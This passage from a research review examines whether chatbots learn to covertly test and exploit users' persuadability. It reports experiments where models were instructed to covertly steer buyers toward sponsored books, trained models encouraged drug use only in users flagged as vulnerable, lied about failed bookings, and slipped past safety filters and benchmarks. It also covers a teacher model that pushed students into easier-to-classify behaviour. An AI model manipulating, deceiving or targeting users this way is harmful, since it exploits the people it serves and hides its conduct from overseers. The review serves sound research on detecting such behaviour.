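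Shopping makes it easier for a chatbot to learn about the person, because customers have good reason to describe what they want. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive after the study, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five recent models. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were "sponsored," which most participants didn't know.

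With the search engine, which ranked sponsored books first, 22.4 percent of people chose a sponsored book. With a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8 percent did. When the chatbot had instructions to steer people toward sponsored books, 61.2 percent chose one, and only 22.3 percent reported noticing any bias. Adding a warning and a "Sponsored" label made little difference, and 55.5 percent still chose a sponsored book. When the instructions also told the chatbot to hide the steering, 40.7 percent chose a sponsored book and 14.6 percent reported noticing bias.

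Readers could tell both the neutral and the persuasive chatbots about their tastes, so the increase from 26.8 to 61.2 percent reflects the effect of changing the chatbot's goal, not of giving it more information about the reader. The persuasive chatbots did use what readers told them, though. They linked a book to the reader's stated preferences or reading history more often when the book was sponsored, by 65 percentage points.

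Conversations in which the chatbot personalized more were also more likely to end with a sponsored choice. But adding warnings about the other books and describing them flatly, with no reason to read them, were more strongly associated with success, and neither tactic requires knowing anything about the reader. The models chose their own tactics, so Salvi and colleagues can't rule out that some readers both prompted more personalization and were easier to persuade. The researchers also suggest that a real advertiser could do better by matching sponsored products to people's preferences instead of choosing them at random.

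Asking whether a customer likes crime novels is part of a bookseller's job, and that preference is not a persuadability trait. A chatbot that asked only about tastes could become very persuasive without covertly testing how persuadable users are. The experiment is therefore better evidence that tailoring helps a chatbot persuade than that such testing does.

### How to measure what testing is worth

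A direct trial would let the chatbot gather its own information and then measure whether that made it more persuasive. All the conversations would need to have the same number of turns, so that questions carried a cost. Researchers could assign people at random to four groups:

1. The chatbot argues from the start, without a profile.
2. The chatbot asks questions, and a separate model chooses its tactic based on the answers.
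3. The chatbot asks the same kinds of questions, but the separate model chooses the tactic based on another participant's answers.
4. The chatbot argues from the start and receives a full profile, including measurements of how the person has responded to different tactics.

If the second group changed their minds more than the third, the answers must have helped the chatbot persuade them, since the experience of being asked was the same for both groups. Comparing the second group with the first would show whether the benefit made up for the turns spent asking. The fourth group would show how much the chatbot could gain if it got the information without having to ask.

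If the second group did better than the third but worse than the first, the chatbot would have learned something useful, but learning it would have hurt persuasion more than the knowledge helped. Deep canvassing might have failed this way, or its questions might not have helped at all. For training, the comparison with the first group matters most, because the reward would depend on the final result.

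Such a trial would have to be large. Estimates in Hackenburg and colleagues' supplement imply that people's final ratings vary with a standard deviation of about 16 points, even after allowing for their initial ratings. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points, researchers would need about 22,000 people in each of two groups. Detecting a gain of 1 point would require about 4,000 per group. Few researchers can afford trials of that size, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many conversations quickly.

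Simulated users are a cheaper alternative, but they can react very differently from people. Moore and colleagues had language models play the person being persuaded, and compared GPT-5's arguments with a crude persuader that just repeated that the proposition was true, or false. On average, the crude persuader changed the simulated users' beliefs more. In one conversation about internet censorship, GPT-5 hardly changed the simulated user's belief, while repetition moved it from 0.03 to 0.92. A chatbot trained on such users could learn tactics that would fail on real people, and its questions might reveal traits that real people don't have.

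Moore and colleagues built a more realistic simulated user that keeps explicit probabilities for several related beliefs and updates them after each message. Repetition changed its beliefs less than GPT-5's arguments did. A language model judge rated how humanlike the conversations were, giving this simulated user 81 out of 100, real people 80, and ordinary simulations about 65. However, it was barely more accurate than the ordinary simulations at reproducing how particular people's beliefs had changed.

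Each of these simulated users also has a built-in susceptibility to logic, emotion or authority. They are useful for studying active testing because the researcher knows the trait and can check whether the chatbot's questions help uncover it.

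## Experiments on whether models learn to test their users

Researchers can set the traits of simulated users in advance, then check whether a model learns to discover those traits during training. Williams and colleagues trained a model to please simulated users, a few of whom were easy to exploit. Wan and colleagues trained a model to learn about simulated students. These two experiments come closest to showing whether training can lead a model to actively test its users without being asked to.

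### Training on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Williams and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They put it in four settings:

| Setting | Turns | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 1 | Supporting a harmful habit | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking tickets | 2 | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
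| Advice on a risky action, such as trying smoking | 2 | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Another language model wrote roughly 130,000 opening situations, so the model being trained never saw the same one twice in a run. In each round of training, it replied to users simulated by a language model, which rated the replies from 1 to 10. Williams and colleagues counted the top sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They trained the model to favor replies like those with a thumbs-up, then repeated the process with the updated model.

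The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although the model could discover it only through random variation in its replies. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has more than three times as many parameters as the first model. The settings were partly artificial, since the booking tool always failed and the risky actions always turned out well. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behavior can emerge and did not aim to estimate how often it would.

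### Singling out vulnerable users

Few real users would reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues also ran a version of the therapy setting in which only some users were vulnerable. Each conversation opened with notes about the user, presented as the chatbot's memory. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and other users as people who make their own decisions. Only the vulnerable users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their harmful habits.

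Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in those users and give everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues wrote two versions of a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work, changing only the notes on his character. A model trained with 10 percent vulnerable users told the man described as dependent to take a small dose to get through the week, and suggested exercise or meditation to the other.

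In their post about the work, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers argue that the number of vulnerable users in the training data matters more than their share of all users. If so, a company with hundreds of millions of users might have enough data for its model to learn to target a group much smaller than 2 percent of them.

This is strong evidence of tailoring, but the model had no need to test anyone. It could see from the notes who was vulnerable, and the conversation ended after its first reply, so a user's answer to a question could not have improved its rating. The model therefore learned to make passive inferences and tailor its replies. In the heat-pump conversation, a model trained this way might exploit a note about the homeowner's obedience to a surgeon, but would have had no reason to learn to ask about experts.

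Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps. Harmful behavior did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps, but the training was unstable, and they concluded that their method did not optimize well enough over longer conversations. These runs are therefore weak evidence of what better training would produce.

### When only the conversation reveals the user's type

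According to the post, the notes partly stood in for what a model could learn about someone over a very long conversation. In follow-up experiments described in an appendix to the paper, Williams and colleagues changed or removed the notes. Half of the users were now vulnerable.

In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described vulnerable users as gullible. During training, the model could evidently use any cue that predicted the ratings, even one unrelated to persuasion.

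Another version had no notes, and the two groups' opening messages were hard to tell apart. The model struggled to distinguish the groups with one turn but did so easily with two.

The version most relevant to active testing gave both groups identical opening messages, so the model could learn a user's type only from later messages. After training, 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, compared with 20 percent of conversations with the others. The model's first reply can't have depended on the user's type, so the gap must have arisen after users answered that reply, unless their answers influenced the language model that judged harmfulness.

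So a model trained only on simulated ratings can learn to use what people reveal during a conversation. Williams and colleagues don't report whether it also learned to draw that information out. It might not need to, because a vulnerable user might reveal a wish for encouragement in answer to almost any sympathetic reply. To test this, researchers could give simulated users the first replies of the original model and of the trained one, and see which replies made the two types of user easier to tell apart. If the trained model's replies did, repeating the training with users' answers swapped would show whether the model learned those replies because the answers were useful.

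The model often misjudged people. If we count each harmful conversation as a guess that the user was vulnerable, the model was right about 78 percent of the time. If only 2 percent of users were vulnerable and the error rates stayed the same, only 7 percent of the harmful conversations would involve a vulnerable user, and the rest would tend to earn poor ratings. For this reason, Williams and colleagues expect the error rates to change with the share of vulnerable users. A model that couldn't identify vulnerable users more accurately might earn the best ratings by giving everyone good advice.

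### Why safeguards missed the targeting

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into the training data. This had little effect in the therapy setting, even when those examples made up 75 percent of the data.

They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training, using several prompts. Filtering often reduced harm, but no prompt worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter missed much of this subtler steering, even though its instructions explained that users couldn't see the tool's errors. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that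 remained.

The training barely changed scores on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The model that targeted 2 percent of users scored about the same as the original, probably because the benchmark questions contained none of the cues that triggered its behavior. Adding safety examples improved the therapy model's scores but did not make it much less harmful to users.

When Williams and colleagues asked the trained models to reason in a private scratchpad before answering, the reasoning usually presented harmful advice as good for the user. In an extreme case, thousands of doctors were certain, according to the notes, that methamphetamine would kill the user, but only one of 20 responses advised against taking it. Occasionally the scratchpad openly described exploiting the user's vulnerabilities. However, the researchers had used a forceful prompt that pressed the model to keep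 explaining its motives. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect what produced its answer. A model that had learned to test people might likewise describe its questions as concern for them.

### Rewarding a model for learning about the user

Wan and colleagues rewarded learning about the user directly. Their model played a teacher, and a smaller model played a student who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After each exchange, a third language model, the classifier, read the conversation and estimated the probability of each preference. The teacher's bonus was the increase in the probability of the student's true preference, *p*:

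bonus = 9 × (*p*_after − *p*_before)

If an answer raised *p* from 0.5 to 0.9, the teacher received a bonus of 3.6 on top of an ordinary reward for the quality of the whole conversation. The baseline model received only the ordinary reward.

By about 10,000 training steps, the model with the bonus had learned to ask about the student's preference in its first turn. Another language model rated it better at personalization than the baseline in 75 percent of paired comparisons of their conversations. The baseline never learned to ask. The classifier still predicted the preferences of the baseline's students slightly better than chance, mainly because students sometimes volunteered them.

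The model with the bonus won 94 percent of comparisons when students preferred stories, but only 56.5 percent when they preferred hands-on activities. The baseline had probably drifted toward hands-on lessons for everyone, so asking mattered most for students whom those lessons didn't suit.

Better personalization didn't always mean better lessons. The model with the bonus won only 40 percent of comparisons with the baseline on overall quality. When Wan and colleagues based the bonus on the logarithm of *p* instead, the model won 74 percent of comparisons on personalization and 57.5 percent on quality. A model can therefore learn to ask about its users without giving worse lessons overall.

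Another version of the bonus was based at each turn on how high *p* was, not how much it had risen. Once the classifier had identified the student's preference, the teacher could keep getting the bonus by prolonging the conversation, and its conversations grew longer and worse. The original bonus avoids this because it gives no reward for a turn that reveals nothing new.

Another version rewarded the classifier's certainty, even when the classifier was wrong. The resulting model steered every student toward hands-on activities. It beat the baseline in 96 percent of comparisons involving students who preferred those activities, but in only 0.5 percent of those involving students who preferred stories. In one conversation, the student asked for stories and games, and the teacher answered as if they had agreed on hands-on learning. A turn later, the student claimed to learn best by doing things.

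Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior". It shows that a model can make a person easier to classify by changing how that person acts. A chatbot rewarded for being certain about how deferential the homeowner is might push them to sound deferential instead of finding out whether they are.

### Why the ordinary model did not ask

Wan and colleagues' baseline may have had no reason to ask about the student's preferred style, because the model that gave the ordinary reward judged whether the lesson was clear and engaging without considering that style. Wan and colleagues say that optimizing this reward hurts personalization, but they attribute the baseline's behavior to receiving a single reward at the end of the conversation.

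The reward might still have depended indirectly on the student's preference, if students became less engaged when a lesson didn't suit them. In the published examples, though, the simulated students are delighted with nearly everything. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, and became more so as the conversation went on, whereas real users were less sycophantic than the models. If users praise every lesson, a model gains little by finding out which one they would prefer.

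Wan and colleagues cite a theorem showing that a bonus of the right form leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If it applied here, asking questions would already have been among the best strategies under the ordinary reward, so stronger training might produce it without any bonus.

However, the theorem may not apply to short conversations. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the changes in *p* over a conversation of *n* turns add up to

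(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + (*p*₂ − *p*₁) + … + (*p*ₙ − *p*ₙ₋₁) = *p*ₙ − *p*₀

The intermediate terms cancel, so the total depends on how well the classifier can identify the student's preference at the end. With two equally likely preferences, a conversation that fully reveals the student's preference earns 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 more than one that reveals nothing. In an endless conversation, discounting would shrink the final term to zero, so the teacher couldn't influence the total. A conversation that stops after a few turns needs a correction at the end to prevent that influence. Without the correction, the bonus rewards the teacher for identifying the student's preference even if the ordinary reward gives it no reason to.

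The baseline's failure therefore doesn't show whether ordinary training can produce active testing, or whether stronger training would. A fairer experiment would use a reward that depends on the user's type, with no bonus for learning that type. Wan and colleagues designed a suitable task, in which a fitness adviser recommends one of eight exercise plans. Each simulated user has 20 attributes, five of which determine the best plan. They report results only for a scripted adviser, which asked two to five questions, depending on earlier answers, and succeeded 88 percent of the time. If a model trained only on the quality of its recommendations began asking such questions, the reward for good recommendations would be a plausible cause.

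Wu and colleagues' *CollabLLM* models learned to ask extra questions, which is some evidence that models could learn to test their users. The questions were about the task, though, not about whether the user was easy to persuade.

### Testing people when told to

Language models can help run adaptive tests when someone instructs them to. In *TestAgent*, Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built a system that tests personality, mathematics and mental health through conversation. A conventional algorithm chooses each question, and a language model rephrases it, reads the person's answer and turns it into a score. If the answer is vague or looks like a guess, the model asks a follow-up question.

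Yu and colleagues report more accurate results with 20 percent fewer questions than the best existing methods, but the gains in accuracy were small. After 20 personality questions, the system correctly predicted people's responses 60.5 percent of the time when it chose questions by Fisher information. The same selection rule without the language model reached 59.1 percent, and choosing questions at random reached 58.6 percent.

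In *AgentCAT* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a language model chooses questions from an existing bank, taking into account each question's difficulty and how the topics are related. A separate module estimates the test-taker's ability. The test-takers are language models that imitate students from real datasets.

In both systems, software outside the language model tracks the person's estimated trait, and the questions have known properties. A chatbot that tested someone covertly would have to work without either. In the study by Peters and colleagues, GPT-4 covertly assessed people's personalities when instructed to, though more roughly than these systems do. Training could therefore reinforce an existing ability to ask useful questions, but a model that can ask them when told to won't necessarily do so on its own.

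### Persuading someone whose views are hidden

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at whether a model tests people on its own, using o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. They told it to persuade someone, hid the information it needed, and left it to decide whether to ask.

The persuader had to get a target to choose a particular one of three policy proposals by revealing facts about the proposals. The target knew only some of the facts. Revealing two specific facts would persuade the target, but revealing everything would lead the target to choose a different proposal. In half of the conditions, the persuader could see what the target knew and wanted. In the rest, the persuader could not see this information but could ask for it.

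The researchers tried three kinds of target: a computer program that made only rational choices and never volunteered information, people playing an assigned role, and people acting on their own views. The table shows how often o3 and human persuaders succeeded, and how many questions they asked per game about what the target knew or wanted.

| Target | Target's views | o3 success | Human success | o3 questions | Human questions |
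|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% | 4.7 | 6.1 |
| Program | Visible | 65% | 22% | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| People playing a role | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| People playing a role | Visible | 66% | 35% | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| People with their own views | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| People with their own views | Visible | 94% | 54% | 1.1 | 1.3 |

A persuader that actively tests its target should ask more when the target's views are hidden. With the program, o3 asked more in that case but made poor use of the answers. It revealed an average of 5.3 facts per game, compared with 2.5 for human persuaders, and did no better than chance.

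With people, o3 asked fewer questions when their views were hidden than when they were visible, so it apparently wasn't asking to fill gaps in its knowledge. It still persuaded about half of them, mostly by giving them a lot of information. People also volunteered some of what it needed to know, which the program never did.

Giving o3 people's own views raised its success rate from 43 to 94 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues found a far smaller benefit from profiles, perhaps because here the views showed exactly which facts would help. But the comparison includes only 41 games, and the difference is no longer significant under looser rules for excluding games. If the difference is real, o3 would have benefited from asking people about their views, but it rarely did. Newer models may plan better, and a model trained to win this game might learn to ask. The experiment shows only that in 2025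 a capable model with a goal of persuading people did not reliably start testing them.

### Exploring without being told

Bandit problems are a simpler test of whether language models experiment on their own. In 2024, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that models often settled too early on an option that had given good rewards. GPT-4 could do better, but only with a carefully designed prompt. It helped to summarize for the model how often it had tried each option and how much reward each had given. A chatbot trying out tactics on the homeowner would have to keep track of those results itself.

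Later studies found similar problems. According to *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), models that weren't directly told to explore often committed early to a poor option. *Failing to Explore* (2026) tested models on interactive tasks such as finding the highest point of a hidden landscape with a limited number of guesses. Simple programs that explored first and then used what they had found beat the models on every task. One model typically found a small peak and spent most of its remaining guesses nearby.

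*Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that models' prior associations with the names of the options also bias their exploration. A chatbot choosing between "cite experts" and "tell a story" would have many such associations from its training data, so it might favor the tactic that sounds more persuasive without checking whether it works on this user.

A model's reasoning may also mention exploration when its choices yield little information. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), reasoning models mentioned exploration in 92 percent of their reasoning traces. But how strongly they expressed an intention to explore was unrelated to how new or rare their choices were, and only weakly related to how much more of the range of possibilities those choices covered. So a chatbot whose reasoning mentions learning about the user may still ask a question that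 reveals little.

Training can make models much better at these problems. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained two small language models on bandit problems with five options and 50 attempts each. After training, the models performed about as well as Thompson sampling, including on problems with six times as many attempts.

But the trained models often achieved this by making better use of what they already knew, rather than by exploring more. They were more likely than the untrained models to abandon the best option early and never return to it. Some were rewarded for copying an algorithm that favors options it has tried less often, and they outscored it on average by exploring less than it did. If training on conversations has the same effect, a chatbot might learn to ask the homeowner one early question about experts, act on the answer, and never check whether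 it had misunderstood.

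## What a model's internal activations reveal about its picture of the user

A transcript shows a chatbot's questions but may not show what the model has inferred from the answers. Researchers can look for those inferences in the model's activations, the numbers it computes in each layer as it processes text. If the model keeps an unwritten estimate of how far the homeowner defers to experts, that estimate must be in its activations.

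### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total into a probability with the same S-shaped curve that item response theory uses. Suppose a probe for deference uses only two activations, with weights of 1.5 and −0.5. If the remark about the surgeon produces activations of 1.2 and 0.4, the total is 1.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.6, which the curve converts to an 83 percent probability that the user is deferential. Researchers choose the weights using conversations with people whose trait they already know, then count how often the probe is right about other people.

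Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, applied this method to LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. They had language models write 13,900 conversations with imaginary users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. They added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation and gave the probe the model's 5,120 activations at the last word of that sentence. They trained the probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest.

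To test whether the model also uses this information in its answers, Chen and colleagues steered it by adding a multiple of the probe's weights to its activations as it wrote. This pushed its internal state toward representing, for example, a user of low socioeconomic status. For each of 30 questions per attribute, they generated two answers steered in opposite directions, and GPT-4 judged which was which. Guessing would be right half the time. They also tried "control probes", fitted at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence.

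| Attribute | Reading probe: accuracy | Reading probe: steering success | Control probe: accuracy | Control probe: steering success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 90% | 96% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 80% | 91% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 87% | 93% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% | 95% | 97% |

In one test, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers shifted its internal representation of the user toward low socioeconomic status, it asserted that there were no direct flights.

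The control probes were slightly less accurate but steered the replies better, so the most accurate probe for an attribute does not necessarily best identify what affects the replies. The added sentence may partly explain this, because it prompts the model to name the attribute, which the model might not otherwise infer while answering a question about flights.

### What the words alone give away

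Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, reanalyzed these conversations with a classifier that used only short sequences of words, not the model's activations. It was right 92 to 98 percent of the time, about as often as the probes. Garg calls the accuracy achievable from simple features of the text the floor.

Suppose that 45 of 50 deferential users mention a doctor, and only 5 of 50 skeptical users do. Guessing "deferential" whenever the word "doctor" appears is right 90 percent of the time. A probe that is right 92 percent of the time has then barely improved on a word search. Garg measures the improvement as a share of the room available:

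(probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the best accuracy possible from the full text. If it is 100 percent, the probe has gained 2 of a possible 10 points over the floor, or 20 percent. If deferential and skeptical users mentioned doctors equally often and no other wording distinguished them, the floor would be 50 percent, and the same probe accuracy would be a gain of 42 of a possible 50 points, or 84 percent.

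The accuracies of all four of Chen and colleagues' reading probes were within the margin of error of the floor. The language models had written the imaginary users to display the attribute, which left little room for a probe to score above the floor. Garg therefore concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal picture of the user.

Chen and colleagues argued that the probes were not just picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose from earlier to later layers. But the reading probes used activations at a final word that was the same in every conversation about a given attribute. At that word, the earliest layers would have little information about the conversation, and accuracy would rise as later layers gathered it, even if they gathered only word counts.

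Probes outperform classifiers based on wording in some other studies. Garg describes one in which probes were trained to recognize true statements using comparisons of numbers, then judged Spanish–English translations with up to 97 percent accuracy. A classifier based on wording, trained and tested the same way, was 49 percent accurate. To test for deference similarly, researchers could train a probe on users who obey surgeons and test it on users who follow a mechanic's advice. A word search for "surgeon" would fail on the second group, but a probe that had found a general representation of deference should still work.

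The steering results don't depend on a probe's accuracy, so the floor does not undermine them. They are evidence that the model would answer differently if its internal state indicated a different kind of user. But the researchers imposed that state, so the results don't show how often or how strongly it arises in ordinary conversations.

### What the model assumes about the user

A model can also act on a mistaken picture of the user. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes a user's true attribute from the model's "revealed belief", the value its answers imply. If a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the dollar exchange rate, and the model gives it in euros, the revealed belief is that the user is French, whether or not that is true.

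Choi and colleagues at the research organization Transluce trained decoders to extract these beliefs. They used *LatentQA*, a method in which a second language model receives activations from the first and answers questions about them in ordinary language. Each decoder began as a copy of the model under study. They trained it on examples in which an instruction gave the model a fact about the user, such as that they exercise a few times a month, and the user then asked a related question, such as how many calories to eat. They kept only the examples in which the model's answer reflected the fact.

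The decoder received activations only from the user's question. The wording of a question about calories is weak evidence of how often someone exercises, so it is a poor explanation for the decoder's success. The model must have carried the user's exercise habits forward from the instruction, though it didn't have to infer them.

Decoding was harder in real conversations. Choi and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, and inferred the model's belief about the user's gender by asking it to write a Wikipedia-style summary and an obituary of the user. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the decoder matched the user's stated gender 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for asking the model directly. In conversations where the summary and obituary revealed the same belief, the decoder matched that belief 73 percent of the time, more often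 than a linear probe trained on users' stated gender.

This distinction would also matter for persuadability. A chatbot that wrongly judged the homeowner to be deferential would still cite engineers, but training a probe on people's true deference would penalize it for detecting that misjudgment.

Asking a larger Llama model directly for the user's gender gave the right answer at most 26 percent of the time. The decoder was right 47 percent of the time, about the same as guessing at random between male and female. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking models about their beliefs may become less reliable as the models become more capable.

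They also tested whether the decoders tracked changes to the model's internal state. When they adjusted the activations until a decoder's output about the user changed, the model's behavior usually changed to match, but only if the decoder used all the layers. A decoder that used one middle layer identified user attributes about as well but worked poorly for changing the model's behavior. In another test, they found sets of 8 to 26 neurons associated with France, India or South Korea. Strengthening the "France" neurons made the model more likely to give France as the user's country, and both kinds of decoder detected the change, although neither had been trained on such edits.

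A decoder can give a plausible but unfounded answer, so Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built one whose evidence people can inspect. For each word, it receives only the 16 most active of 32,768 learned concepts, each with a short description. Its question-answering training left out gender and age, yet it answered questions on these topics about as well as a decoder without the 16-concept limit. The relevant concepts can be indirect. In one example with a male user, they were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

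### Topics that look like traits

Evidence from real conversations suggests that models often infer less about their users than results from invented ones imply. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used more than 34,000 conversations from PRISM and a second collection to fit and test probes for attributes such as age, gender, ethnicity and education. They tested the probes on people whose conversations had not been used to fit them. When a probe had to choose between two equally common groups, the best scores were around 70 out of 100, where guessing scores about 50. With more groups, the best scores were around 40. A much larger model, Kimi K2.6, guessed seven attributes from the text and did better than always naming the most common group on only two of them.

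Neplenbroek and colleagues then added questions to the ends of the conversations, such as what salary to ask for in a new job. The average recommended salary differed by at most $571 between demographic groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the earlier conversation best predicted the advice. The models tended to recommend higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about looking for a job.

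For Google's Gemma model, the average difference in recommended salary between two people was:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same demographic group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different demographic groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added about $180, while changing the group added at most $14. But people in different groups tend to choose different topics. Younger users talked more about looking for work, which helps explain why the models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. Topic still predicted the advice in the second collection, where the researchers who gathered the data had supplied most of the opening messages, so topic can't have been just a proxy for who the user was.

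The heat-pump conversation has the same ambiguity. The remark about the surgeon suggests deference, but it also introduces medicine, a subject on which people often cite experts. The chatbot might cite heating engineers just because medicine came up, without representing anything about the homeowner. An experimenter could check by having another homeowner describe the same operation but admit to ignoring the surgeon's instructions. If the chatbot cited engineers equally often to both, the topic would be the better explanation.

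### Tracing the steps from cue to reply

Circuit tracing could address the same question from inside the model, by estimating how much each part contributes to a particular output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that these parts can be individual neurons. On a grammar task, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce almost all of a Llama model's preference for the correct verb.

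Arora and colleagues also asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Getting to the answer, Austin, requires first identifying the state as Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. They found neurons for that step, and suppressing those neurons made the model name the capitals of other states instead. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could make the model favor the state over its capital.

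A model that tailored its reply to the homeowner's deference would also have to link the surgeon to deference, and then deference to the engineers. If suppressing the neurons for deference stopped the chatbot from citing engineers but left it able to discuss surgery and heat pumps, that would be good evidence that it was tailoring its reply to the trait. Without that intermediate step, the chatbot might be linking one kind of expert directly to another.

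These neurons would probably be harder to find than those for a country. Choi and colleagues could trace the neurons that made "France" a likely next word, but no single word shows that a model represents someone as deferential. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that even a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Whose activations the persuasion probes read

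The study closest to persuadability is *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana, 2025), which describes probes for whether someone had been persuaded, for their personality, and for the persuader's use of logic, emotion or credibility. The activations came from a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, as it read transcripts of finished conversations, not from the persuader. In one of the two test collections, the persuaders were people asking others to donate to charity. In the other, GPT models played both sides. The probes therefore show what a model can detect when reading persuasive conversations, but not what a chatbot represents while persuading someone.

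In the conversations between people, the probe for success worked best around the middle, when people usually said whether they would donate. In the conversations between GPT models, it worked best near the end, again when the decision came. The probe seems to have detected decisions already expressed, which would be little help to a persuader choosing what to say next. It also wrongly counted friendly closing remarks such as "Have a nice day!" as signs of success.

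The personality results were mixed, and no method was best for every trait. Early estimates of low agreeableness or high neuroticism identified many of the people who refused to donate, but these estimates partly reflected the refusal itself. In one conversation, the neuroticism estimate fell to its minimum when the person agreed to donate, which a lasting trait would not do. Jaipersaud and colleagues compared the probes with language models prompted to make the same judgments. A baseline using only word counts would show how much the probes detected beyond friendly or hostile wording.

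### Does uncertainty lead to questions?

These studies support representation and tailoring, the first two of the four claims about covert testing, for attributes such as gender and country, at least when the cues are clear or the researchers steer the model. They provide little evidence of either for persuadability. They don't address the other two claims, because they all examine what a model does with information it already has, and none measures whether gaps in that information influence what it asks.

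Researchers could measure this with simulated homeowners. Half would be deferential, but the opening messages wouldn't reveal which ones. Before each of the chatbot's replies, the researchers would copy the conversation and have the model predict many times whether the homeowner would follow an engineer's recommendation. The share of "yes" predictions would be the model's revealed belief about the homeowner's deference. The researchers could then train a probe to predict that belief from the model's internal activations, and check that it outperforms a baseline that uses only word counts.

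If the model tests its users, it should choose more revealing questions when it is uncertain about a user's deference. The answer to "Do you usually go with what experts say?" would move a belief of 50 percent up or down by more than 20 points, but a belief of 95 percent only to 98 or 84 percent. The researchers would have to compare conversations at the same turn, because early turns tend to have more uncertainty and more questions of every kind. They would also need to check that uncertainty about deference doesn't increase questions about the age of the boiler just as much.

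Steering would provide a stronger test. If a model only tailors its replies, it should cite engineers more often when steered toward "deferential" and less often when steered toward "skeptical". If it is testing the user, it should ask fewer questions about deference when steered far enough in either direction, because its internal state would already contain an answer.

The estimated probability of deference at which a model asks such questions most often could also suggest their purpose. A model that measured deference for its own sake would ask most often near 50 percent, where it is least certain. In the renovation example, citing engineers becomes the better tactic once the probability passes one third, so a model that asked only to earn more reward would ask most often near that point.

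A belief near 50 percent is hard to interpret by itself, because a model with no representation of deference might also make evenly split predictions. The researchers would first need to confirm that steering changes those predictions. They could then repeat the experiment on the same model before and after reward training to see whether training strengthened the link between uncertainty and questions. All of this requires access to the model's activations, so researchers outside the companies could do it only with models whose weights are public.

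## What field studies and deployed chatbots show

Most people talk to chatbots whose weights are private. Evidence about those conversations comes from field experiments, audits of apps, and disclosures by companies and their employees. This evidence gives some idea of what a chatbot could gain from testing how persuadable its users are, and of how companies use people's reactions in training, but nobody collected it to find out whether chatbots run such tests.

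### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a field experiment on universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to every person. The researchers built a chatbot app much like ChatGPT, with web search, voice and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting to know the app.

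The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, of 1,422 people, the model had hidden instructions to argue against each participant's existing view of UBI. It was to do this in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject fitted naturally, as in a chat about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used an ordinary version of the app. At the end, one of those two groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

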